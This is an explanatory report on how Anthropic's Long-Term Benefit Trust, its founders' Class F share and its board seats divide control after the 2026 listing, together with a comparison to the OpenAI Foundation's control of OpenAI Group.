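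Anthropic's charter states its public benefit purpose, and the company has changed the wording before. The 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a programmer who compared the filings. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. A future board might want a narrower purpose, or one that left more room for commercial goals.

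Fried and Reiter give conflicting answers on whether the trust could veto a change to Anthropic's public benefit. They write that the trust has a right only to notice of certain transactions, which do not include such a change, and one of their tables lists the trust as having no veto rights. Another table, which compares Anthropic with OpenAI, lists changes to the public benefit as something the trust can veto.

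AI Lab Watch's reading of the 2024 charter supports the text. It found that changing the article on Class T stock or the article on amendments required special approval, but the public benefit is in a different article. The reading is by someone who disclaimed any legal expertise and covers an older charter, so the question remains unsettled, though the evidence against a veto is stronger than the evidence for one.

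Even without its own veto, the trust could block the change indirectly, because the four Class T directors could refuse to propose it, just as they could refuse to propose dropping PBC status. A veto would be more secure, because the trustees could use it even if one of their directors disagreed or a seat was empty.

### How the trustees could stop a release

The trustees choose directors who can stop the company's decisions, but they cannot intervene directly themselves. Descriptions of the trust often make this power sound direct. Announcing a new trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, went further and said in its summary that the trust can stop the company's decisions.

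If the trustees thought that a forthcoming model was too dangerous to release, they would have to act in steps:

1. **Find out about it.** The notice provisions may not cover an ordinary release, so the trustees would rely on their directors, on what executives told them or on their own requests for information.
2. **Persuade the board.** The trust has an advisory role as well as the power to elect directors, as Anthropic (2026) noted in January. The directors can ignore the advice.
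3. **Win a vote.** If four directors agreed, the board could order the company's executives to hold the model back.
4. **Replace directors who refused.** The trustees could remove some or all of the Class T directors and elect people who shared their concern.

New directors would also need time to prepare, because the safe harbour for PBC directors covers only informed decisions. If they joined the board on Monday and voted on Tuesday to cancel a product worth billions, shareholders could easily argue that the decision was uninformed. They would be safer voting for a short delay while they studied the test results.

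The trustees are therefore better placed to influence how Anthropic makes decisions over several years than to stop a release planned for next week. They could look for directors who would insist on seeing safety tests before every major release, or who would appoint a chief executive with the same view. This fits Anthropic's expectation that the trust would deal with long-range issues and leave ordinary business alone. But a decision about a single model can be both commercial and long-range, and neither the company's account nor its lawyers' explains who decides how to classify it.

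## How did going public change control of Anthropic?

When Anthropic went public, the trust kept its four board seats, and the co-founders gained effective control of the other three through a new Class F share. Anyone can now buy and vote ordinary stock, but this single share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders even if they all vote together.

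The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest for any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. According to the first reports, Anthropic was expected to use the usual remedy, a class of stock with several votes per share. In September 2026 it instead asked shareholders to approve a design that separates voting power from ownership almost completely. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traced that design to the data analysis company Palantir.

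Anthropic described the structure in the prospectus it filed on October 26. It planned to issue the Class F share immediately before the offering closed, and the offering closed on November 20.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, earlier shareholders and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
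| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None |
| F | The Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

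The public can buy only Class A shares. The offering included 1.127 billion of them, about 6% of the company. Anthropic sold most of these shares, and existing holders sold a small part. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

Amazon and Google have no general vote, although together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N shares. If either company sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain a vote. This would not weaken the founders, because the same 49.9% of the vote would be spread over more shares.

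### How the Class F share works

The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 that the Class A shares carry. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the founders would own a smaller fraction of the company, but their Class F share would gain enough votes to stay at 50.1%.

Unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A founder's extra votes usually come with shares that are worth money, so a founder who sells or gives away enough of those shares loses control.

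Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their equity and keep their voting power. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares. Amodei's would be about 1.3% of the company at the listing, less than the 2% in earlier reports. The seven founders together own roughly 9%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. An individual founder could give away 98% of their equity and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted.

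*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the Founder LLC's initial members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, along with Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Ben Mann is not among them, but Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

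A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the whole 50.1% share. With all seven still members, that takes four founders. The number needed falls as founders leave. If only three remained, two could settle any question that needs a simple majority of the general vote.

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and are divided three to three on a merger, while 70% of the Class A votes favour it. Then 70% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, and shareholders would approve the merger. While the Class F share exists, ordinary shareholders decide votes mainly when the founders have no majority.

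The share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Starting ten years after the listing, the founders can also choose to give up control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

### Four seats, three seats and none

The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the general vote fills the other three. The Founder LLC has a majority of that vote, so it can fill all three without public investors' support. An investment fund that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the vote and could not elect a director the founders opposed.

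Venture investors lost the right to elect their own director. Under the September charter, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The general vote now fills that seat, so its holder depends on the founders' support. The general vote also fills the two seats that common stockholders used to fill, which belonged to Dario and Daniela Amodei.

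On a full board, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they vote together. They could, for example, dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But they could not keep him off the board, because the founders would decide who filled his seat at the next election. A new chief executive might have to work with Amodei while he remained a director and had a say over the Class F share.

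As before the listing, one of the trust's four directors can change the outcome of a vote by siding with the other directors. The board probably does not split this way on most business, but the count matters for the rare decision on which the trustees and the founders disagree.

### When one of the trust's seats is vacant

One of the trust's four seats was still vacant in late October 2026. According to loops, the vacancy dates to May, when Jay Kreps resigned. The table shows which group of directors would win if the two groups disagreed on a vote, depending on how many of the trust's seats are filled.

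| Trust's seats filled | Trust's directors | Other directors | Result if each group votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
| Three | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Two | 2 | 3 | The other directors win |

It is unclear whether the chief executive kept the tie-breaking vote after the listing. That vote was in the September charter, which Anthropic has since replaced, and neither KSL nor 凤凰网 mentions it in describing the new structure.

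If the rule still applies, a single vacancy lets Amodei's side win contested votes. If it no longer applies, a tied motion fails and existing plans continue, which would often suit the executives too. For example, if the company plans to release a model and the trust's three directors propose a delay, a tied vote would let the release go ahead. But if company policy requires the board to approve releases, a tie would stop the release.

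Outsiders could not easily tell why the trustees had taken more than five months to fill the seat. The trustees can fill three of their four seats without anyone else's agreement.

### The employee vote

The fourth Class T seat, unlike the other three, belongs to a "designated" director. The trustees choose who fills it, but the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve their choice, or their decision to remove the designated director without cause (that is, without alleging misconduct). If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

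The check applies only to this seat, which 凤凰网 describes as one of the trust's four. Zinner also finds an extra approval requirement for a single seat. The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock, which the company issues to staff but not to the co-founders. 凤凰网 does not report what majority they need or how votes are divided among them. Those details could matter a good deal. One vote per person would favour recent hires, because the company has grown quickly, while votes based on seniority would favour people who have worked with the founders for years.

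The trust's majority depends on this one seat. Without it, the trustees can freely choose three directors and the founders three, so the designated director decides any vote on which those two groups disagree.

If the trustees wanted to stop a release that the founders and the designated director supported, they could replace their other three directors with the most cautious people they could find and still lose by four votes to three. To win, they would have to remove the designated director. If the committee refused, the employees would decide the matter by vote. If the trustees won that vote, the committee could object to their choice of successor and send that decision to the employees too.

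The committee and the employees can turn the trustees down but cannot put their own candidate in the seat, so the founders cannot use this procedure to gain a fourth director of their choosing. The procedure helps the founders most when the designated director already agrees with them. If that director agrees with the trustees instead, the trustees keep their majority and have no reason to start the procedure.

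There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role. They can use their vote to resist if the trustees, who answer to no outside group, become erratic or fall under an outsider's influence. Employees also know more about Anthropic's models than most shareholders do, and some joined because of the company's stated mission.

But employees have a financial interest in the company's decisions. Many technology workers receive much of their pay in stock, so a long delay to a major product could cost them a lot of money. The trust's terms are meant to keep its trustees free of that interest. 凤凰网 compares the vote with events at OpenAI in 2023, when employees loyal to Sam Altman helped to reverse the board's decision to dismiss him, and observes that Anthropic seems to have written this kind of employee power into its structure. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because OpenAI's employees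 got their way by revolting, without the formal vote that Anthropic's employees have on one director. Anthropic's employees could still threaten to leave over other decisions.

### Controlled-company status and the committees

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its usual requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee.

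Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Amodei is the company's president and board chair, a member of the Founder LLC, and the chief executive's sister. That committee can refuse the trust's choice of designated director. It also gets advance notice of new trustee appointments, according to Zinner, though the trustees decide them by majority vote.

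KSL attributes the controlled-company status to the trust's power over the board. If that is right, the trust's majority is the legal basis for an exemption that lets Amodei, a co-founder, help decide whether one of the trust's choices goes to an employee vote. Amodei is one member of the committee and may not be able to determine its decision alone, but an ordinary listed company would have to leave that decision to independent directors.

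The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. The trust elected both members, so no other directors vote on the committee. Neither is an AI researcher, and they would have to rely on staff or outside experts to interpret a technical safety report. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and the third trust-elected director on the board at the time, was the lead independent director.

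None of this gives the trustees a role in running the company. Popular AI points out that Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

### What happens when the founders leave

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size. Directors will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. On a board of seven, the groups would have two, two and three members.

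Many companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election gets only a minority of the seats. Most large US companies now elect every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. KSL links Anthropic's choice to the company's long-standing worry that AI could fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

Once the founders had left and the Class F share was gone, ordinary shareholders would control the general vote for the first time, but they would still elect only three directors. If each of the three groups contained one of those seats, investors who disliked the company's direction would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and the trust's four directors would still outnumber the replacements.

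The effect on the trust is harder to predict. As long as it keeps four seats, it should become more powerful, because no single holder could fill all the others anymore. But longer terms could also make it harder for the trust to replace directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Suppose the trustees elect a director in 2040 and decide a year later that the director takes too many risks. If the charter preserves the trust's present right to remove directors, they can remove this one at once, subject to any remaining check on the designated seat. If the default rule applies, they may have to wait until the term ends in 2043.

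Anthropic probably intends to preserve the trust's right to remove the directors it elects. The prospectus describes the trust's authority to "elect and remove" them in general terms, and a trust without the power to remove them would be much weaker than the one the company has described since 2023. KSL's account of the staggered board does not address removal.

Shareholders could eliminate the trust's special stock with a large enough majority vote. The staggered terms would then matter more, because ordinary shareholders would elect all seven directors and a buyer would have to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority of the board.

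### Protection for the mission, or a rival to the trust?

Anthropic's prospectus calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Stated like that, the claim depends on investors trusting them. A better argument for the Class F share starts from what would have happened without it.

If public shareholders had been able to elect Anthropic's directors, much of the voting power would have gone to investment funds with no commitment to the company's public benefit, because the founders own about 9% of the company and its large partners mostly cannot vote. Those funds could have filled three board seats. They would then have needed only one of the trust's directors to win a vote, and a profitable release or a generous takeover offer might have persuaded one. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026)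 expected Anthropic to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. Investors who lose patience can sell their shares but cannot elect new directors.

The founders can also block many decisions they cannot make alone. Outside shareholders cannot approve a merger or abandon PBC status if the founders object, because the remaining votes add up to less than half. Anyone seeking control of Anthropic would have to win over the founders, the trust, or both.

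The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity make them somewhat less likely to put their own wealth first, but do not remove the financial incentive. At the offer price, a founder with 240 million shares has promised to donate about $16 billion. A founder who cares about the causes it will support may want that to grow to $32 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the same structure very differently, arguing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' help. On this view, the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

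This seems right as a description of everyday power. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and they can keep three directors on the board for as long as they like. But "overrule" is too strong a word for the employee vote, which lets employees reject the trustees' decisions about one seat but not the decisions of the directors who hold the other three seats. The trustees lose only if the designated director agrees with the founders and the employees protect that director. This is quite likely in a dispute where the founders are popular with their staff, and much less likely where they have lost the staff's confidence.

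Another objection is that the trust was meant partly to restrain Anthropic's leaders, who now control the general vote. When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, one of its examples was making sure that leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. The Class F share protects the company from investors who want it to move faster, but not from founders who want to move too fast. To restrain the founders, Anthropic still depends on the trust, whose majority now depends on a director whom the trustees cannot freely choose or replace.

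The founders' supporters can argue that the trust's directors would be in no better a position, and probably a worse one, if investment funds held the other three seats. That is a good reason to keep the general vote away from investors, but it does not explain why the nominating committee also needs a check on the trust. Anthropic could have given the founders their 50.1% and left the trustees free to choose all four of their directors. The risk of bad trustees is a better reason for the check, but it would be more convincing if the committee that starts the process did not include one of the founders.

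## Who can change or end the trust?

Anthropic's shareholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent if a very large majority of them agree. The designers call this power a failsafe, and some analysts call it a kill switch. How much it threatens the trustees depends on the size of the required majority and which shares count towards it.

### Three routes to an amendment

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an important change to the trust or its powers:

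- The trustees and the shareholders agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's board agree to it. This route closed once the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board, in November 2024.
- A supermajority of shareholders approves it without the trustees.

The second route let the company correct an experimental design quickly. If it had stayed open, the trustees could have changed their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

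The first route may now depend mainly on the co-founders. If shareholders can give their agreement by an ordinary majority of the general vote, the Class F share of that vote is enough. Four founders and the trustees could then make changes that every other shareholder opposed.

The third route is the override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without it shareholders could do little about trustees who stopped filling board seats or fell under a rival company's influence. The designers also wanted it to protect shareholders' interests in general, and nothing in their account requires shareholders to show that the trustees did anything wrong, so shareholders could use it against careful, honest trustees whose decisions cost shareholders money.

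The designers set the required majority to rise over time. They expected the company to learn from experience with the trust, and they thought a firmer commitment would matter more as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

### From an undisclosed figure to 85%

In 2023 Anthropic said only that changes without the trustees' consent would take "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders. The first numbers came from its charter, which members of the public can obtain from the State of Delaware. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, used an AI model to check claims about the charter's threshold in March 2026. By its summary, the rule had two stages:

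- **At first:** there were two alternative routes, one of which required 75% of the voting power.
- **From one year after the trust gained its majority, so from November 2025:** one route required 85% of the voting power. The other had several conditions, including the support of 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders.

The Financial Times also reported a figure of 85% in 2026.

The alternative route matters because a minority of outside shareholders might not be able to block it. Any two founders could block it if all seven have equal holdings, because six founders would have 86% of the founders' stock but five would have only 71%, which is short of the required 75%.

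These numbers applied to changes to the charter, but the override is presumably in the trust agreement. They probably applied to both documents, because Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement, the charter and the related contracts all use a "single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus on October 26, 2026, three years after it announced the trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the filing's 33. Less than three weeks before the filing, loops had called on the company to release the agreement.

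The 85% figure predates the listing and may no longer apply. When Anthropic went public, it replaced its charter and created new classes of shares, either of which could have changed the threshold or which shares count toward it. KSL's report on the filing gives no percentage.

Employees may also have a say under the new rules. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes their planned Class E stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes it as voting on "specified protections". If those protections include the trust's own terms, the founders and employees might be able to amend the trust together, which would be far easier than getting approval from 85% of all shareholders. Mowshowitz's remark that the two groups can overrule the trust would then apply to the whole trust, not just to the designated director's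 seat.

### Who could block an override at 85%

If the threshold is still 85%, any group with more than 15% of the counted votes can block an override. The table shows roughly what share of the votes the largest holders would have had at the listing under three possible counting rules.

| Shares that count | Co-founders | Amazon | Google | Able to block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class N | 9% | 14.6% | 13.4% | None of them |
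| Class A only | 14% | 0% | 0% | None of them |
| Class A and Class F | 57% | 0% | 0% | The co-founders |

If every share with a financial stake counts, Amazon falls just short of being able to block an override alone. It would need the support of a shareholder with a little over 0.4% of the company, and any one of the founders holds enough. Amazon and Google could easily block an override together, but to carry one out they would need the support of holders of another 57%.

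If only Class A shares count, the founders fall just short. Each has about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion between them. Class N shares make up about a third of the company, including Amazon's and Google's stakes, the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the shares other suppliers bought at the listing. That leaves about 12 billion Class A shares, and each founder holds about 2% of them.

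The founders' 14% is close enough to the threshold that small changes matter. If business partners hold another 4% of the company as Class N shares from earlier investments, the founders' fraction of Class A rises above 15%. If Amazon sells its whole stake to unaffiliated investors, those shares become Class A and the founders' fraction drops below 12%.

If the threshold is a percentage of all voting power, and not just of the votes cast, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against the override. Even at 14%, the founders would then need only another 1% or so of Class A shares to go unvoted to block an override. Many small investors never vote, so an override against the founders' wishes would be very unlikely.

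This protection will weaken as the founders give away their shares. Once they have donated 80% of their equity, they will have less than 3% of today's Class A stock. But they may keep some of the votes on the shares they donate. Rijo reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which are permanent permissions to vote their Anthropic shares. Similar proxies on future donations would let the founders keep voting those shares too.

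Counting the Class F share would let the founders block any override of the trust for as long as the share exists, but it would also make an override easier if they wanted one. With the Class F share and their own stock, they would start at 57% and need about 65% of the other Class A votes to reach the threshold, compared with about 83% if only Class A counted.

### Ending the trust, converting its share and outvoting its directors

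Suppose the trust's directors delay releasing a lucrative model and other shareholders object. The shareholders' simplest response is to persuade one of those directors to change sides, which would end the delay without reducing the trust's powers.

A second possibility is to convert the Class T share into ordinary common stock, which would end the trust's right to elect directors. loops found that before the listing, this required both a supermajority of several classes of shareholders and the trustees' consent.

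Shareholders with enough votes to use the override could abolish the trust or rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent. They could, for example, amend the trust agreement to compel the trustees to approve a conversion. The consent requirement therefore protects the trustees well against a board or an ordinary majority of shareholders, but offers little protection against shareholders who can use the override.

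The Class T stock has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg notes, while the Class F share disappears when enough founders have left. But Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's stock will disappear too. According to KSL, the company said in its filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

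Those provisions would be a poor substitute for the trust. Shareholders can rarely win a lawsuit over how directors balance a PBC's interests, and a new board could propose dropping PBC status.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Shareholders can use the override to change the trust's terms, while a lawsuit would ask a court to make the trustees follow the existing terms. Only the company and certain long-standing groups of shareholders can sue, and Morley and colleagues did not say in their 2023 account how large a stake those shareholders need or how long they must have held it. The right to sue probably does not include a right to end the trust, because the override already gives shareholders a way to do that.

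The waiting period probably deters investors from buying shares just to sue the trustees. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at the listing could not sue them a week later for being too cautious. Amazon and Google might qualify to sue even though they have no general vote, because the lawyers' summary refers to equity, not voting power.

The company or a qualifying group of shareholders could ask a court to step in if the trustees elected a director in return for a private payment. They could also sue if the trustees broke their terms by ignoring the public's interests whenever profit was at stake, but they would have the least reason to. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models would have a reason to sue but no right to enforce the trust.

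Anthropic itself is also poorly placed to enforce the trust's terms against the trustees. Its board would normally decide whether to sue, but the trustees choose most of the board, and directors might hesitate to sue people who can remove them.

### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The argument started from the override and went roughly as follows:

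1. Shareholders can change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent.
2. The required majority was unknown, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it easily.
3. The threat could restrain the trustees even if nobody ever used the override.
4. Anthropic could have published the details at little cost, so its silence suggested that they would look bad.

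The designers' account confirms the first step, but the second looks much weaker than it did in 2024. With a threshold of 85%, Amazon and Google are far better placed to block an override than to carry one out, and if Class N does not count, they have no say. The co-founders now matter more. If the Class F share counts, or if the co-founders and employees can amend the trust together, the co-founders may be able to change it with much less outside support than Stein-Perlman feared investors would need.

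The third step is the hardest to test, because the public would not know if trustees held back out of fear. But a threat that requires 85% of the votes is credible only when almost every shareholder is angry. If their directors delayed a model by three months, trustees could reasonably expect some shareholders to support them and others not to vote. They would have more to fear if their directors refused a takeover at twice the share price, since most investors would lose money as a result.

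The 85% figure is evidence that Anthropic's secrecy was not meant to hide an easy way for investors to take over. One commenter on the post suggested that the company might have kept quiet because the trust was too strong. After the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman at OpenAI, investors might have worried about trustees who could upset the business. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's major investors surely knew the details already. Stein-Perlman added that the company sometimes boasted of the trust's independence and of some investors' dislike of it.

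The demand for disclosure was reasonable whatever the motive. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman in reply to the post that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. The trust agreement came out more than two years later, with the paperwork for a stock market listing.

Other commenters objected to the word "powerless". One argued that a power still exists when it has legal and political limits, and compared the trust to a US president, who has real power even though Congress can override a veto. This commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%.

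The reply was that a president's veto does little when the other party has a disciplined supermajority in Congress. This is fair, and it shows why share ownership matters as much as the threshold. An 85% rule would offer little protection if three allied funds owned 90% of the counted shares, but it offers much more when the founders hold 14% and thousands of other investors hold the rest.

The commenters also disagreed about how to judge a structure that outsiders cannot fully inspect. One thought that most boards work poorly, especially in extreme cases, and that the public should assume the same of the trust until Anthropic proved otherwise. Another distinguished structures whose design guarantees failure from those that look sound but fail in practice. An 85% threshold helps against the first kind of failure but not the second, in which trustees have the legal power to act but employees,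 customers or investors make it too damaging to use.

Few people in this debate wanted trustees nobody could overrule. Stein-Perlman accepted that some other group might need power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. One commenter suggested giving large shareholders less weight in an override vote by counting the square root of each holding. An investor with 10,000 times as many shares as an employee would have only 100 times as many votes. The commenter recognised that Amazon or Google could get around this by splitting its stake among many small companies, unless the rules prevented it.

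Fried and Reiter think the override usefully deters the trustees from acting unreasonably. This partly answers their complaint that nobody outside the trust can replace bad trustees. The deterrent works best against behaviour that almost everyone would condemn, such as leaving the board without directors or using the trust to help a competitor.

The shareholder vote works less well as a test of whether the trustees are being reasonable about safety. Shareholders lose money if a model is cancelled, while most of the people it might have harmed own no Anthropic stock. A decision could be right for the public and still lose investors so much money that 85% of them want to remove the trustees' powers. The trust's survival could then depend on the co-founders, who might be the people the trustees were trying to restrain.

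## How does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI's company?

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC mainly through Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they generally carry no vote.) The stock lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director and veto changes to the company's purpose. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model.

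### The capped-profit company

OpenAI filed its founding certificate in Delaware on December 8, 2015. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to advance "the private gain of any person". Critics of OpenAI's later restructuring quoted that phrase in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. With a cap of 100 times the original investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything beyond that. Such a cap would matter little at an ordinary startup, but a company that built AGI might earn far more than its investors were allowed to receive.

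The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in all decisions. OpenAI had said the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have stopped running the company and become a minority shareholder in it. Not For Private Gain estimated the nonprofit's proposed stake at roughly 9% to 19%, based on press reports.

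SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in spring 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

By then both attorneys general were examining the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that Rob Bonta of California had asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of its charity. Both had leverage because a lawsuit by either could have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline.

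OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a rival. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers for that purpose. Besides protecting a mission from investors, such powers protect the people already running the company.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the plan on May 5 only partly satisfied its critics. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of an ordinary PBC would not have to put the mission first, even if a nonprofit appointed them. In a May 15 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said it was confident that it would continue to comply fully with its legal obligations. The final deal settled the dispute with a compromise in which directors must put the mission first on safety and security but balance interests on other matters, like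 the directors of any other PBC.

The nonprofit gave up the profit caps and its right to govern AGI in return for keeping control. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI technology, though its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if AGI is verified, according to Fortune (2025).

### Who owns OpenAI

When the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, OpenAI gave the ownership as follows:

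- Microsoft: about 27%
- the OpenAI Foundation: 26%
- current and former employees and other investors: 47%

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the higher the price goes. OpenAI has not published the number of shares involved.

Critics disputed whether the Foundation got a fair price. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The nonprofit had reportedly owned only about 2% of the earlier company directly, but it was also entitled to all profits above the old caps. That entitlement might have been worth nothing or trillions of dollars, so whether the price was fair depends on how likely OpenAI was to exceed the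 caps. Moelis advised Delaware on the transaction, and Bonta's agreement not to object relied on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

The warrant could also affect safety decisions. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards the Foundation for speed even when the public might need more careful decisions.

The value of the Foundation's holding has since risen. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report from December 2026 that the Foundation had become the country's largest charity. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) still put its stake at 26% in July. If both figures are right and the $167 billion is all OpenAI shares, the company was worth about $640 billion. A higher valuation would mean that new share sales had diluted the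 Foundation's stake below 26%.

The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors even if its stake were diluted. That right comes from its Class N shares, so, as Bracy points out, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

### Appointments and vetoes

The California Attorney General's six-page *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the Foundation's powers. It confirms the Foundation's power over directors and lists its vetoes.

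 The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the article of its charter that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes in director elections, with an exception for some issues of Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

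If OpenAI Group's directors agreed to sell the company to Microsoft, the Foundation could block the sale, whatever the price. It has no veto over ChatGPT's price or whether it carries advertising. To change those decisions, the Foundation would have to persuade or replace the directors.

The Foundation keeps this control only while it holds its Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. The board would have to justify doing so under its duty to the mission. It would probably also have to notify Bonta's office 21 days ahead, because the memorandum requires notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control.

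### Why other shareholders can rarely remove a director

Other shareholders can help to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they would find it hard to do so without the Foundation. If votes follow ownership at the restructuring, these shareholders hold 74% of the votes, and about 90% of those would have to favour removal to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft could block such an attempt alone, since the remaining shareholders have only 47%.

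Even a successful vote would achieve little. These shareholders could remove at most a third of the board each year, or three of nine directors, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements.

The right could still have some effect. Not For Private Gain notes that shareholders could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission, and it becomes easier to use as the Foundation's stake shrinks. With a 20% stake, the Foundation would lose a vote to remove directors if 83% of the other votes went against it. With no ordinary shares, it would lose if two-thirds did. If the Foundation sold its equity, it would keep its power to appoint directors, but shareholders could remove them more easily.

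### The safety-only rule

OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The memorandum links this rule to a provision of Delaware law that lets a charter alter how a board manages a company.

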